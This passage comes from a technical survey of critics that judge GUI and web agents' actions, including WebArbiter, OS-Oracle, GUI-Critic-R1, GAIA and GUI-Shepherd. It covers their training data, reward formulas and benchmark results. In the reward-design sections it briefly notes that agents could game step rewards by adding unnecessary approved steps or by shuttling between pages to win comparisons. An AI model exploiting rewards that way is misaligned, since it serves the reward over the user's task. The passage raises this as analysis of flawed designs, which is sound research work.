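Zhang and colleagues trained WebArbiter on about 30,000 pairs from Chae and colleagues' WebPRM Collection, so the correct step is again the one a human expert took. First, OpenAI's o3 wrote justifications for about 10,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters learned to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO to the remaining pairs, which trained the critic and left the agent unchanged.

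For each pair, the critic writes seven justifications. A justification gets a reward of +1 if it ends by naming the expert's action and −1 otherwise. If five of the seven name the expert's action, those five get an advantage of about +0.63 and the other two about −1.58. The reward depends only on the action named, not on the quality of the reasoning.

The labels are also unreliable. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, checked 100 of WebArbiter's pairs by hand and found that 30 of the rejected actions were valid alternatives. In those cases, the training reward penalises the critic for accepting another workable route. Zhang and colleagues criticise checklists for the same kind of inflexibility.

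Peng and colleagues also found that both actions have the same type and refer to elements on the page in only 24.19% of the pairs. In many of the others, a critic can pick the right answer by noticing that an element doesn't exist, without considering the task. They built a replacement dataset, SurfPRM-Data, in which the wrong actions use real elements on the page, such as the link to the 1984 film of *Dune* when the user wants the 2021 one. The share of pairs meeting both conditions rose to 74.60%, and in a sample of 100 pairs only 12 rejected actions were valid.

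### A benchmark across four sets of sites

*WebArbiter* also introduces WebPRMBench, a benchmark of 1,150 steps, each with one correct action and four rejected ones. Of these steps, 707 come from Mind2Web, 201 from WebArena, 212 from WorkArena's office tasks, and 30 from AssistantBench, which uses open-ended tasks on live websites. The correct actions come from successful runs, from which annotators removed any detours they found. The rejected ones come from models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

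Zhang and colleagues removed rejected actions that might have worked, first by rule and then by hand. This makes the labels more reliable, but as a result the benchmark doesn't test whether a critic can choose between two reasonable actions.

The WebArbiter paper reports pairwise accuracy, the share of single comparisons in which the critic prefers the correct action, and best-of-n accuracy, the share of steps in which the correct action beats all four alternatives. The table gives best-of-n accuracy for three critics and for the untrained base model of the larger WebArbiter. The last column is the average of the three middle ones.

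| Critic | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average of all four | Average without Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.18% | 42.79% | 53.33% | 35.85% | 42.78% | 43.99% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 73.69% | 43.88% | 30.00% | 25.53% | 43.28% | 33.14% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.39% | 71.64% | 63.33% | 64.62% | 65.50% | 66.53% |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion parameters | 89.53% | 68.66% | 70.00% | 70.19% | 74.60% | 69.62% |

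WebArbiter beats GPT-5 by 9.1 points on the overall average, but its training data comes from Mind2Web's sites, and without Mind2Web the lead is about 3 points. Peng and colleagues tested newer models on the other three parts, where Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 68.71%, within a point of WebArbiter. The averages weight each part equally, so one AssistantBench step moves the overall average by 0.8 points.

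On WebPRMBench, Web-Shepherd scores much lower outside Mind2Web, but in Chae and colleagues' own test it was right on 94.2% of WebArena steps, even when it wrote its own checklists. WebPRMBench has more WebArena steps and different rejected actions, and the two teams may have run the critic differently. Because we don't know how much each of these differences contributed to the 50-point gap, the lower scores are not strong evidence that checklists transfer badly.

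The comparisons between versions of WebArbiter are better controlled:

- **Reinforcement learning alone** raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 42.78% to 48.33%. It did very well on Mind2Web (86.00%) but fell below the untrained model on WebArena and AssistantBench.
- **Imitating o3 alone**, with 10,000 pairs, gave 60.25%. Training on the same pairs with only the final answers gave 53.96%.
- **Both stages without principles**, so that the critic reasons in prose but doesn't first set out criteria, gave 55.16%. This version beat the full one on Mind2Web (94.34%) and lost by 27 points on WebArena.

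Stating the criteria therefore seems to help mainly on unfamiliar sites, which supports Zhang and colleagues' case for deriving them from the page.

A critic can also improve in this way without writing out its reasoning. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) adds a model that predicts, in words, what each action would do to the page. During training, a judge reads the prediction and has to pick which of two pages actually followed the action. A Qwen2.5-7B critic that gives only an answer averaged 55.80% on WebPRMBench without these predictions and 72.70% with them, close to WebArbiter's 74.60%. The predictions also address the errors that both WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd make in judging an action's effects.

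### Guiding agents on WebArena-lite

Zhang and colleagues then used WebArbiter to guide agents on WebArena-lite, with five candidate actions at each step. Peng and colleagues later ran the same kind of test with two critics built on the newer Qwen3.5-9B. They trained one on WebArbiter's 10,000 first-stage examples and the other on SurfPRM-Data. Neither critic had a reinforcement learning stage. The figures below are averages over five sites, so they differ slightly from the share of all tasks completed.

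| Critic | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.48% | 31.90% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 24.47% | 33.03% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.34% | 40.65% |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion parameters | 40.52% | 47.01% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebArbiter's first-stage data | 32.92% | 38.15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SurfPRM-Data | 36.31% | 46.11% |

WebArbiter clearly beats having no critic, but its lead over Web-Shepherd, about 6 points with either agent, is less certain. Zhang and colleagues copied the Web-Shepherd and no-critic results from the earlier paper, whose percentages are consistent with a total of 165 tasks, while their own are consistent with 155. If those totals are right, the two agents completed 63 and 72 of 155 tasks with WebArbiter, and 57 and 65 of 165 with Web-Shepherd. Each difference in completion rate is only a little more than one standard error.

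Differences in the software around the agent can matter more than that. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, GPT-4o without a critic completed 13.94% of WebArena-lite tasks, less than half the figure in the table. Choosing among five of its own proposals raised this to 21.82%, and adding the predicted effects raised it to 28.48%. These three figures come from the same setup, so they are easier to compare than figures from separate papers.

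The critic that Peng and colleagues trained on WebArbiter's first-stage data scored slightly below Web-Shepherd's published results, so imitating written comparisons is not clearly better than using a checklist. WebArbiter's advantage, if real, may depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

Benchmark accuracy also predicts these results poorly. On WebPRMBench's WebArena steps, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.72% and Web-Shepherd 43.88%. But when they served as critics for working agents on the same family of sites, GPT-4o-mini barely improved on having no critic, while Web-Shepherd added about 9 to 11 points.

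### What a ranking leaves out

Absolute scores are hard to compare across checklists. A score of 0.5 means one thing on a three-item checklist and another on a five-item list that includes a nonexistent filter. Peng and colleagues therefore prefer to compare two actions on the same page. But these comparisons discard information about progress. The Bradley–Terry loss, for example, uses only the difference between two actions' scores, so adding the same amount to every score on a page does not change the loss. That shared amount reflects how far the task has progressed. It could be small on the home page and large at the checkout, but comparing actions within each page would not reveal this.

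Some uses of a step critic need that part. Chae and colleagues triggered revisions when a score fell, and WebOperator keeps a queue of candidates from different pages. WebArbiter's prompt describes only the current page, so it can't support either use without changes. Its verdicts also can't show that a run is making progress, whereas Web-Shepherd's rising scores did.

A ranking also always has a winner, even when every candidate is bad. Suppose the basket holds a £45 kettle by mistake, and the agent proposes placing the order, creating an account or adding a second kettle. The agent will carry out whichever action wins the tournament. With absolute scores, a developer could stop the agent when every candidate falls below a threshold, although the threshold would need testing on each kind of site. With a comparative critic, the developer could simply add "stop and ask the user" to every tournament,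 so that the agent acts only if an action ranks above stopping.

Zhang and colleagues used WebArbiter only to choose actions and left its use as a training reward for future work. The easiest way to turn its verdicts into a training reward would be to sample five actions on one page and reward each by the share of the other four it beats. If the verdicts are consistent, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. GRPO can use these rewards because it needs only differences within a group. The best action gets an advantage of about +1.41, even if all five actions are useless. The average reward stays at 0.5 however good the policy becomes, so it can't show whether training is working.

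Whole runs are harder to compare because WebArbiter needs candidate actions from the same page. Four attempts at buying a kettle may be on four different pages by the third step. Training could instead sample alternatives at each page and reward the chosen action for beating them. But an agent moving back and forth between the basket and the product page could win most of those comparisons if its other proposals were worse. Adding up the wins would therefore reward unnecessary steps, just as adding up raw checklist scores would.

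## OS-Oracle and GUI-Critic-R1: checking an action before it is executed

A critic that only ranks actions can't reject them all. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a critic, OS-Oracle-7B, that judges each proposed action by itself, answering Yes or No to whether it helps complete the task. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a similar critic for phones, GUI-Critic-R1, which also suggests what to do instead.

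### Propose, check, revise

GUI-Critic-R1 receives the instruction, a written history of earlier actions, the proposed action, and a screenshot with a red mark where a click would land. It describes the screen, predicts what the action would do, and explains whether that would help. It then gives a verdict of Correct or Incorrect and a suggestion of up to 20 words. If the verdict is Correct, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the agent receives the critique and the suggestion in its next prompt and decides again.

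If the kettle agent proposes "Create account and continue", GUI-Critic-R1 should reject it and suggest guest checkout. OS-Oracle-7B has no separate field for suggestions, but its explanation can contain one. In a calendar task, the user wanted a meeting at 17:00, but the agent had selected 18:00 and was about to click "OK". OS-Oracle-7B rejected the click and recommended going back to change the time, while GPT-4o, acting as the critic, approved the click. Wu and colleagues allow the agent up to three new attempts before execution proceeds, so a bad action can still be executed after repeated rejections.

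Unlike best-of-n selection, a written correction can introduce an action the agent had not considered. But the agent has to understand the correction and act on it, and a mistaken critique can lead it to an action worse than any it would have proposed itself.

The correction loop can be faster than scoring a pair of candidates, because the agent only produces another action after a rejection. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, timed agents on web tasks. A step took 8.2 seconds without a critic and 14.8 with GUI-Critic-R1. With each of two critics that scored a pair of candidates, it took 31.8 and 41.7 seconds respectively. Those two critics ran on a model that reasons at length, which probably explains part of the difference.

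A critic could also wait until the action is done and compare the screens before and after. *VisCritic* (2026) recommends this by default, because checking in advance requires predicting the next screen. Wanyan and colleagues' results show that this prediction is hard. With GPT-4o as the critic, their agent's success rate rose from 22.4% to 25.0% when GPT-4o was shown the result of each action, but stayed at 22.4% when it evaluated actions in advance. However, checking afterwards doesn't help if the action has already deleted a file or placed an order.

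### Turning correct actions into wrong ones

Public recordings of people using phones and computers contain almost no wrong actions. Failed agent runs contain plenty, but the faulty steps are difficult to identify. Wu and colleagues therefore start with recorded correct actions and change the action or its context to produce four kinds of error.

| Error | How Wu and colleagues create it | Example from the kettle task |
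|---|---|---|
| Failed operation | Type before clicking the text field, repeat a click that already worked, or scroll at the end of a page | Typing "kettle" before the search box is active |
| Poor recovery | Insert a screen from a similar run as if the agent had reached it by mistake, and label every action except Back as wrong | Scrolling through the delivery policy |
| Mistimed ending | Declare an unfinished task complete, or add actions after the task is done | Stopping at guest checkout without ordering |
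| Wrong element | Move a click to another button, link or field on the screen | Opening a toaster instead of the kettle |

For the last kind, a program detects the elements on the screen, divides the screen into quarters and picks at most one element from each quarter. Wu and colleagues then give GPT-4o the type of error they created and the reason it is wrong, and GPT-4o writes an explanation. They discard the sample if GPT-4o's verdict contradicts the label. The finished dataset has 162,760 correct and 150,667 wrong actions from seven sources. About 58% come from phones, 23% from desktops and 19% from the web.

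Wanyan and colleagues collect wrong actions from a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instead of altering correct ones. They ask it what it would do on the recorded screens and keep the answers that simple rules mark as wrong. GPT-4o then judges the samples, and they keep those where it agrees with the label. This leaves about 11,000 samples, 6,000 of which include written reasoning. Wanyan and colleagues hide the label from the models that write the reasoning, because they worry that the models would otherwise reason backwards from it. Wu and colleagues' method carries that risk, and it probably also weakens their filter, since GPT-4o is less likely to dispute a label that comes with a justification.

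### Errors that are too easy, or not errors

A critic trained on artificial errors may learn to spot only obvious ones. Wanyan and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing the sampled mistakes in their training data with random actions. The critic's accuracy on new phone instructions fell from 69.20% to 50.46%, about the same as random guessing.

Wu and colleagues made artificial errors that are more realistic than random actions. They trained two critics on the same 50,000 correct actions, adding 50,000 artificial errors for one and 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had judged wrong for the other. On a test of 738 actions labelled by people, the critic trained on artificial errors scored 60.03%, the one trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 55.42%, and the model they both started from scored 58.27%. Artificial errors were therefore better training data than GPT-4o's labels, which lowered the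 score. But the gain from artificial errors was less than two points, which could be chance on a test of this size.

Some artificial errors are valid actions. If the person in a recording chose the £32 kettle, moving the click to a £30 kettle beside it produces an action that is labelled as an error but would complete the task. On the delivery-policy page, using the search box might work as well as pressing Back.

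Lee and colleagues measured this problem in their own data. They had a model choose from 12 kinds of error and alter correct actions in plausible ways. Three of the researchers then tried to pick the correct action in 50 unlabeled pairs. Their majority choice matched the label 72.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The more plausible an artificial error is, the more likely it is to be a reasonable action. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) reduces this risk by asking for natural mistakes that leave the screen unchanged, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. Such actions are almost always useless, but this restriction excludes mistakes that take the agent to a different screen.

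### Rewarding the advice

Both teams first train the critic to imitate the labelled examples and then apply GRPO, with the critic as the policy. Wanyan and colleagues reward three parts of its answer:

reward = 0.8 × (verdict is correct) + 0.1 × (suggestion matches the recorded action) + 0.1 × (format is correct)

Another language model decides whether the suggestion matches the recorded action. A valid suggestion that differs from the recording earns no suggestion reward. A match adds only 0.1 to the score, but this can strongly affect training because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose the critic writes six critiques of "Create account and continue", all rejecting it in the right format, and three suggest the recorded action, guest checkout. Those three earn 1.0 and the others 0.9, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Once the critic reliably gets the verdict right, the suggestion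 alone determines what training reinforces. Removing the suggestion reward lowered the share of suggestions matching the recorded action from 52.43% to 47.71%.

Wu and colleagues found that their critic sometimes contradicted itself after ordinary GRPO. In one task, it explained why clicking "Get started" was wrong and then answered Yes. They added a small reward for consistency, which a program checks mainly by counting words such as "valid" and "incorrect" in the explanation. Consistency rose from 90.51% to 99.59%, while accuracy fell from 66.12% to 65.31%. The loss may be worthwhile, because the agent relies on the explanation to revise a rejected action.

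### GAIA's data loop and one-word verdicts

In *GAIA*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) take their examples of wrong actions from the agents that the critic will guide. They run two versions of UI-TARS, a model built to operate screens, on recorded phone tasks and compare each proposed action with the recorded one. This gives about 134,000 correct and 137,000 wrong actions for training a critic. The critic then picks from eight proposals at each step, and they label its choices in the same way. They add about 81,000 of these labelled choices to the training data and train a second critic, which can learn from the first one's mistakes.

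Most of the benefit came from the first round. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks that span several apps, 32.9% of UI-TARS 1.5's steps matched the recording without a critic, 47.8% with the first critic, and 50.2% with the second.

The labels are rough. A click counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's size from the recorded click, so a click on "Create account" could easily be accepted when the recording chose "Continue as guest". Tapping a Back icon counts as wrong if the recording used the phone's own Back function, even when both lead to the same page. Wang and colleagues use the same rules for testing, so a critic can improve its score partly by learning the conventions of the recordings. They did not test whether the critic helps agents complete more tasks on a working phone.

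GAIA's critic outputs either "correct" or "wrong", and the probability of "correct" serves as the score. Wang and colleagues argue that long reasoning does not help with such an intuitive judgement, citing research on motor skills and board-game experts. Their one-word critic reached 83.19% accuracy, against 70.82% for a version that reasons first. But the one-word critic was trained on about 270,000 samples and the reasoning critic on only 30,000, so this comparison doesn't show whether reasoning helps. In Wanyan and colleagues' experiment, leaving the written reasoning out of the first training stage lowered accuracy slightly, from 69.20% to 67.84%.

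The stronger argument for one-word verdicts is speed. Proposing and judging eight actions took 3.3 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for one. A single word is enough to choose among proposals, but it doesn't help an agent correct a mistake. If GAIA's critic rejects all eight proposals, the agent executes the first one anyway.

### Accuracy on recorded screens

Wu and colleagues built a test called OS-Critic Bench from 738 actions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed on phone, desktop and web screens. Human experts marked an action correct if it advanced the task, even if it differed from the recorded action. Half the actions are correct, so guessing would score 50%.

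| Critic | Phone | Desktop | Web | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no critic training | 58.45% | 61.18% | 54.73% | 58.27% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.13% | 59.21% | 60.81% | 59.49% |
| GPT-4o | 62.79% | 63.82% | 58.78% | 62.20% |
| GPT-5 | 69.18% | 73.68% | 59.46% | 68.16% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 70.78% | 65.79% | 62.16% | 68.02% |

GUI-Critic-R1 does little better here than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. On Wanyan and colleagues' own test, it scored 14 points higher on new instructions, but less than two points higher on apps that weren't in its training data, a difference of two actions out of 114.

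OS-Oracle-7B and GPT-5 have almost the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues' published scores imply that OS-Oracle-7B approves about 86% of correct actions and half of wrong ones, while GPT-5 approves about 67% of correct actions and 31% of wrong ones. Suppose an agent is right on 80 of 100 steps. OS-Oracle-7B would reject about 10 of the 20 wrong actions, along with 11 or 12 correct ones. GPT-5 would reject about 14 wrong actions and 26 correct ones. Most rejections would be mistakes for both models, so the agent's response to an unjustified rejection matters a lot.

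### Whether the agent can use the advice

*OS-Oracle* appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Its supplement reports tests on working software with OSWorld, which consists of desktop tasks, and AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks on an emulated phone.

| Agent | Critic | OSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | None | 29.2% | 31.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GPT-4o | 28.5% | 30.2% |
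| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-Critic-R1 | 24.2% | 31.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OS-Oracle-7B | 31.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 5.0% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o | 4.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GUI-Critic-R1 | 5.8% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | OS-Oracle-7B | 11.6% | 31.9% |

OS-Oracle-7B raised UI-TARS's scores by about two points on each benchmark, but raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's by 6.6 and 9.5 points. GPT-4o judges actions more accurately than GUI-Critic-R1 on OS-Critic Bench, yet UI-TARS did slightly worse with either as its critic than with no critic. Wu and colleagues conclude that UI-TARS is too weak at following instructions to make good use of feedback. UI-TARS is otherwise capable, and without a critic it completes almost six times as many OSWorld tasks as the larger, general-purpose Qwen model.

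Another explanation is that an agent that usually fails has little to lose. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this as a formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of tasks the agent fails without a critic, r is the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. On OSWorld, p is 95% for Qwen and 70.8% for UI-TARS. If r were 7.6% and d were 12.2% for both agents, Qwen would gain 6.6 points and UI-TARS 1.8, which are the gains in the table. The OSWorld results could therefore occur even if both agents use feedback equally well.

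On AndroidWorld, if the critic's rates were the same for both agents, it would have to rescue 28% of failures and spoil 54% of successes. It is harder to believe that a useful critic spoils over half of an agent's successes, so a difference between the agents is more likely on this benchmark. But with Qwen as the agent, the figures for the GPT-4o and GUI-Critic-R1 critics, 24.0% and 29.4%, are identical to those that Wanyan and colleagues reported with GPT-4o as the agent. For the Qwen2.5-VL-72B agent, they reported 22.4% and 27.6%. The baseline of 22.4% also matches theirs. If Wu and colleagues took these numbers from the earlier paper, differences in software could account for some of the 9.5-point gain.

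Vasudev and colleagues offer better evidence that a critic's effect depends on the agent, although they studied text agents. Given one failing and one successful case, their critic assigned the failing one a higher risk 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, undoing actions left GLM-4.7 at 70.3% but cut MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.0%. Neither intervention included an alternative action, so a critic with good suggestions might do less harm.

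By Vasudev and colleagues' formula, a critic helps only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). They recommend estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before deployment. In one such trial on simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, which was above the threshold of 82%. In the full test, warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Stronger agents don't always benefit either. Across web, phone and desktop tasks, Lee and colleagues found that GUI-Critic-R1 raised Qwen3-VL-32B's average success rate from 31.0% to 32.4% but lowered Gemini-3-Flash's from 41.4% to 36.1%. These are single runs, so the 1.4-point gain means little. In one case, the agent said it would click "Sales", but its coordinates pointed to "Catalog". GUI-Critic-R1 approved the action because the stated intention was right.

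To prevent this, Lee and colleagues hid the stated intention in 30% of their own critic's training samples. On web tasks, checking actions with this critic raised Gemini-3-Flash's success rate from 30.5% to 35.1%. Having the critic summarise the agent's progress, without checking any actions, raised it to 42.9%, and doing both raised it to 45.5%.

An agent doesn't have to respond to criticism if developers use the critic's verdicts to select its training data. Wu and colleagues collected 10,000 phone steps from two agents and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate the steps. The model completed 12.07% of AndroidWorld tasks after training on all the steps, and 15.52%, or four more tasks, after training only on those OS-Oracle-7B approved. The verdicts were used here to filter steps for imitation rather than as rewards in reinforcement learning.

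## GUI-Shepherd: human labels for single phone actions

In reinforcement learning, a critic can judge an agent's actions throughout training, whereas a critic that filters steps for imitation is used only before training starts. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, used reinforcement learning to train a phone agent with a critic that had learned from human judgements of single actions. They also used the same critic to choose among actions proposed by the agent without this training, so the two uses can be compared directly. The agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which gained only about two points from OS-Oracle-7B's written critiques.

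### What the annotators judged

The critic, GUI-Shepherd, was trained on 52,000 interactions, half correct and half wrong. Agents produced 26,000 during complete runs in AndroidWorld. These runs show every stage of a long task but cover few apps. For the other 26,000, an agent proposed a single action on each of a set of screens from AndroidControl, a large collection of recorded phone tasks. These screens add many more apps and layouts.

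An in-house team labelled each action as helping or hindering the instruction. An action could therefore count as correct even if it differed from a recording, and the labels don't depend on manufactured errors. Chen and colleagues dropped the actions that annotators marked "unsure". This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the hardest decisions, such as whether to press the ambiguous "Continue" button at the guest checkout. The critic still has to score such steps when it guides an agent.

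GPT-4o then wrote a rationale for each label. Under its prompt, dismissing a pop-up, exploring sensibly and correcting an earlier mistake are correct, while going in circles or ignoring a much more direct route is wrong. The prompt also includes the correct action, with an instruction never to mention having seen it. Wanyan and colleagues hid the label from their models to prevent this kind of backwards reasoning.

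GUI-Shepherd is a version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B trained to write a rationale followed by True or False. As Chen and colleagues define it, the critic judges an action from the instruction and the current screenshot, which can be too little information. In one of the prompt's examples, the user wants to delete the contact John Smith, but the agent selected John Appleseed earlier and is about to confirm the deletion. GPT-4o can spot the mistake because it receives the history of the run, but a critic that sees only the confirmation pop-up might miss it. *StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists GUI-Shepherd among the critics that often miss evidence from distant steps. *GUI-PRA* (2025) criticises standard step critics for judging a screen in a single pass. Its own critic uses visual tools to inspect parts of the screen, and agents gained an average of 5.0 points more on AndroidWorld with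 it than with standard step critics.

### From a verdict to an advantage

During training, each step earns a reward with two parts:

reward for a step = w₁ × (critic's verdict) + w₂ × (format score)

The format score penalises output that the software can't read as an action, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The examples below leave out the format score. They use 1 for an approved step and 0 for a rejected one, as Chen and colleagues did in their AndroidControl training.

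PPO compares these rewards with the predictions of its second model, the value model. Chen and colleagues gave this model the critic's weights as a starting point. They calculate the advantage of step t as follows:

Aₜ = Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ × [rₜ₊ₖ + γV(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁) − V(sₜ₊ₖ)]

Here r is the reward for a step, V(s) is the reward the value model predicts from screen s onwards, and k counts forward from the current step to the end of the run. The term in square brackets is how much better or worse a step turned out than the value model predicted. As before, γ is the discount factor, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the differences at later steps count towards the current step.

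Suppose a kettle is in the basket, γ is 1 and λ is 0. Each step's advantage is then its reward plus the value model's prediction after the step, minus its prediction before the step. Before checkout, the model predicts two more approved steps, choosing guest checkout and placing the order. After a click on either checkout button, it predicts one more. "Continue as guest" gets a reward of 1, so its advantage is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. "Create account" gets a reward of 0, so its advantage is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. The search at the start of the run has an advantage of 0 in both cases, so the penalty falls only on the wrong click. A larger λ would spread some of the penalty back to earlier steps.

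PPO can also locate the mistake with an outcome reward if its value model has learned that creating an account leads to failure, because the model's prediction then drops at that click. But the value model has to learn this from the final results of many runs, whereas the critic provides the information immediately.

The step reward has no term for final success. Chen and colleagues use AndroidWorld's check of the phone's final state to train their outcome-reward agents, but not their step-reward agents. Placing the order therefore earns the same 1 as any other approved step, and an agent could earn more reward by adding approved steps, up to the limit of 15 steps per run.

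Another risk is that nothing corrects the critic's regular mistakes. If GUI-Shepherd often approves "Place order" when a ticked box further up the form opens an account, the agent will learn to place such orders, even though those runs would all fail the final check. Hao and colleagues reduce both risks by keeping the outcome in their advantage formula and adding step scores at half weight. But leaving the outcome out could let developers train an agent in apps where no program can check the result.

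### Training the agent or choosing its actions

Chen and colleagues tested both uses on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. The last column of the table shows their percentages as numbers of tasks. ARPO is an existing GRPO-based method that they adapted from desktop tasks.

| Agent | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, no further training | 32.8% | 38 |
| The same, after ARPO with outcome rewards | 37.0% | 43 |
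| The same, after PPO with outcome rewards | 37.0% | 43 |
| The same, after PPO with GUI-Shepherd's step rewards | 40.5% | 47 |
| No further training, GUI-Shepherd choosing among three actions | 37.9% | 44 |

The agent completed nine more tasks than the original with step rewards and five more with outcome rewards, so judging steps instead of outcomes added four tasks, or 3.5 percentage points. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two of these percentages is about 6.4 points. The lead of step rewards over outcome rewards is therefore only about half a standard error, and their 7.7-point gain over the original agent is only about 1.2 standard errors.

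Other results on the benchmark suggest that this much variation is normal. *AndroidWorld* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, ran one unchanged agent with three sets of randomly chosen task details, such as dates and names, and the agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) removed the final goal check from its phone agent and ran 90 of the tasks twice. The success rate fell by 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 10.6 to a gain of 3.3. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that tasks in the same app tend to succeed or fail together, so calculations that treat them as independent usually understate the uncertainty.

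The 15-step limit may also favour step rewards. In Hao and colleagues' tests on AndroidWorld, agents averaged 18 to 22 steps, so 15 is probably too few for some tasks. If an agent can never finish a task within the limit, it learns nothing about that task from outcome rewards but still learns from step rewards. Chen and colleagues could reasonably count this as an advantage of step rewards, but it might shrink with a longer limit.

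In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on AndroidWorld. It completed 54.31% of tasks after training with outcome rewards and 56.03%, or two more tasks, when they used GUI-Critic-R1's right-or-wrong verdicts as step rewards. Step rewards did better in both experiments, but neither gain is large enough to rule out chance.

The comparison between training and selection is just as uncertain, since only three tasks separate them. They differ more clearly in the computation they need. For training, Chen and colleagues ran eight emulated phones at once, with eight more in reserve in case a connection failed, and put the critic on a separate server. Each update used eight runs of up to 15 steps, so the critic made up to 120 judgements per update. Once training ends, the agent works without the critic. Selection needs no training of the agent, but it adds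 computation to every step for as long as the agent is in use. With three candidates, a 15-step task takes 45 proposals and 45 judgements, each with a written rationale.

Selection is an easier task for the critic than training. It has to rank a few actions on one screen, and Chen and colleagues avoid ties by using how strongly it favours True. Scoring every action on a screen too high doesn't change the ranking there, but in training it rewards the agent for staying on that screen. Over many updates, the agent may also start to try actions unlike those the annotators labelled, where the critic is least reliable.

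Training can achieve more than selection, which depends on the agent proposing the right action again on every run. If the agent tries an unusual but correct action during training, PPO can make that action more likely from then on. A developer could also train an agent with the critic and then use the critic to choose the agent's actions, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether better labels make better agents

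Human labels are expensive, so Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could replace the annotators. They trained separate critics on human labels and on labels GPT-4o produced under two prompts. Human experts checked 100 labels from each source. Each critic chose actions for the original agent, which completed 38 tasks without a critic.

| Source of labels | Labels correct | Critic's accuracy | Success rate | Tasks completed |
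|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% | 39 |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% | 40 |
| Human annotators | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% | 42 |

More accurate labels went with a more accurate critic and a more successful agent, which Chen and colleagues take as support for paying annotators. But the agent completed only three more tasks with the best labels than with the worst. In their main results, the agent completed 44 tasks instead of 42, even though GUI-Shepherd was again trained on human labels and used only to choose actions. They don't explain this difference, which is as large as the one between human labels and the better set of GPT-4o labels.

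The critic's accuracy is stronger evidence because it measures single judgements, whether or not the agent finishes the task. But if people also labelled the test actions, the critic trained on human labels would have had an advantage from learning the annotators' habits. Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's labels were poor training data.

GPT-4o does much better as a labeller here than as a critic on OS-Critic Bench, where it was right on only 62.2% of actions. The prompt may explain part of the gap. The one prompt Chen and colleagues publish for GPT-4o's scoring includes the correct action, which a critic doesn't have in normal use.

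At an assumed 20 seconds per decision, labelling 52,000 actions would take about 290 hours. Whether a gain of two tasks justifies that time depends on how the developer will use the critic. The study only uses the critic to select among three candidates, where a wrong label matters if it changes which one is chosen. Label quality could matter more in training, because the agent learns from the critic's regular mistakes.

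### Practising in the test environment

Half of GUI-Shepherd's training data came from AndroidWorld, the environment where Chen and colleagues measured its main results. AndroidWorld changes details such as dates and names between attempts, so the critic can't succeed by memorizing particular answers. But the apps keep the same buttons, menus and layouts, and the critic was trained on thousands of labelled actions in them.

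Some researchers set aside part of the benchmark for this reason. *Dyna-Mind* (2025) trains agents on 81 of AndroidWorld's 116 task types and tests them separately on the other 35. Chen and colleagues report no such split, so their results don't show whether GUI-Shepherd can judge task types missing from its training data.

Agents can do much worse in unfamiliar apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same goals in AndroidWorld's original apps and in others that do the same job. For example, an agent had to set an alarm for 6 pm in different clock apps. Eleven agents averaged 38.7% on the original apps and 27.3% on the new ones, and those that did well on the original apps lost the most. The study didn't test critics, but a critic that has learned which button saves an event in one calendar app could have the same difficulty in another, and GUI-Critic-R1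 improved very little on apps outside its training data.

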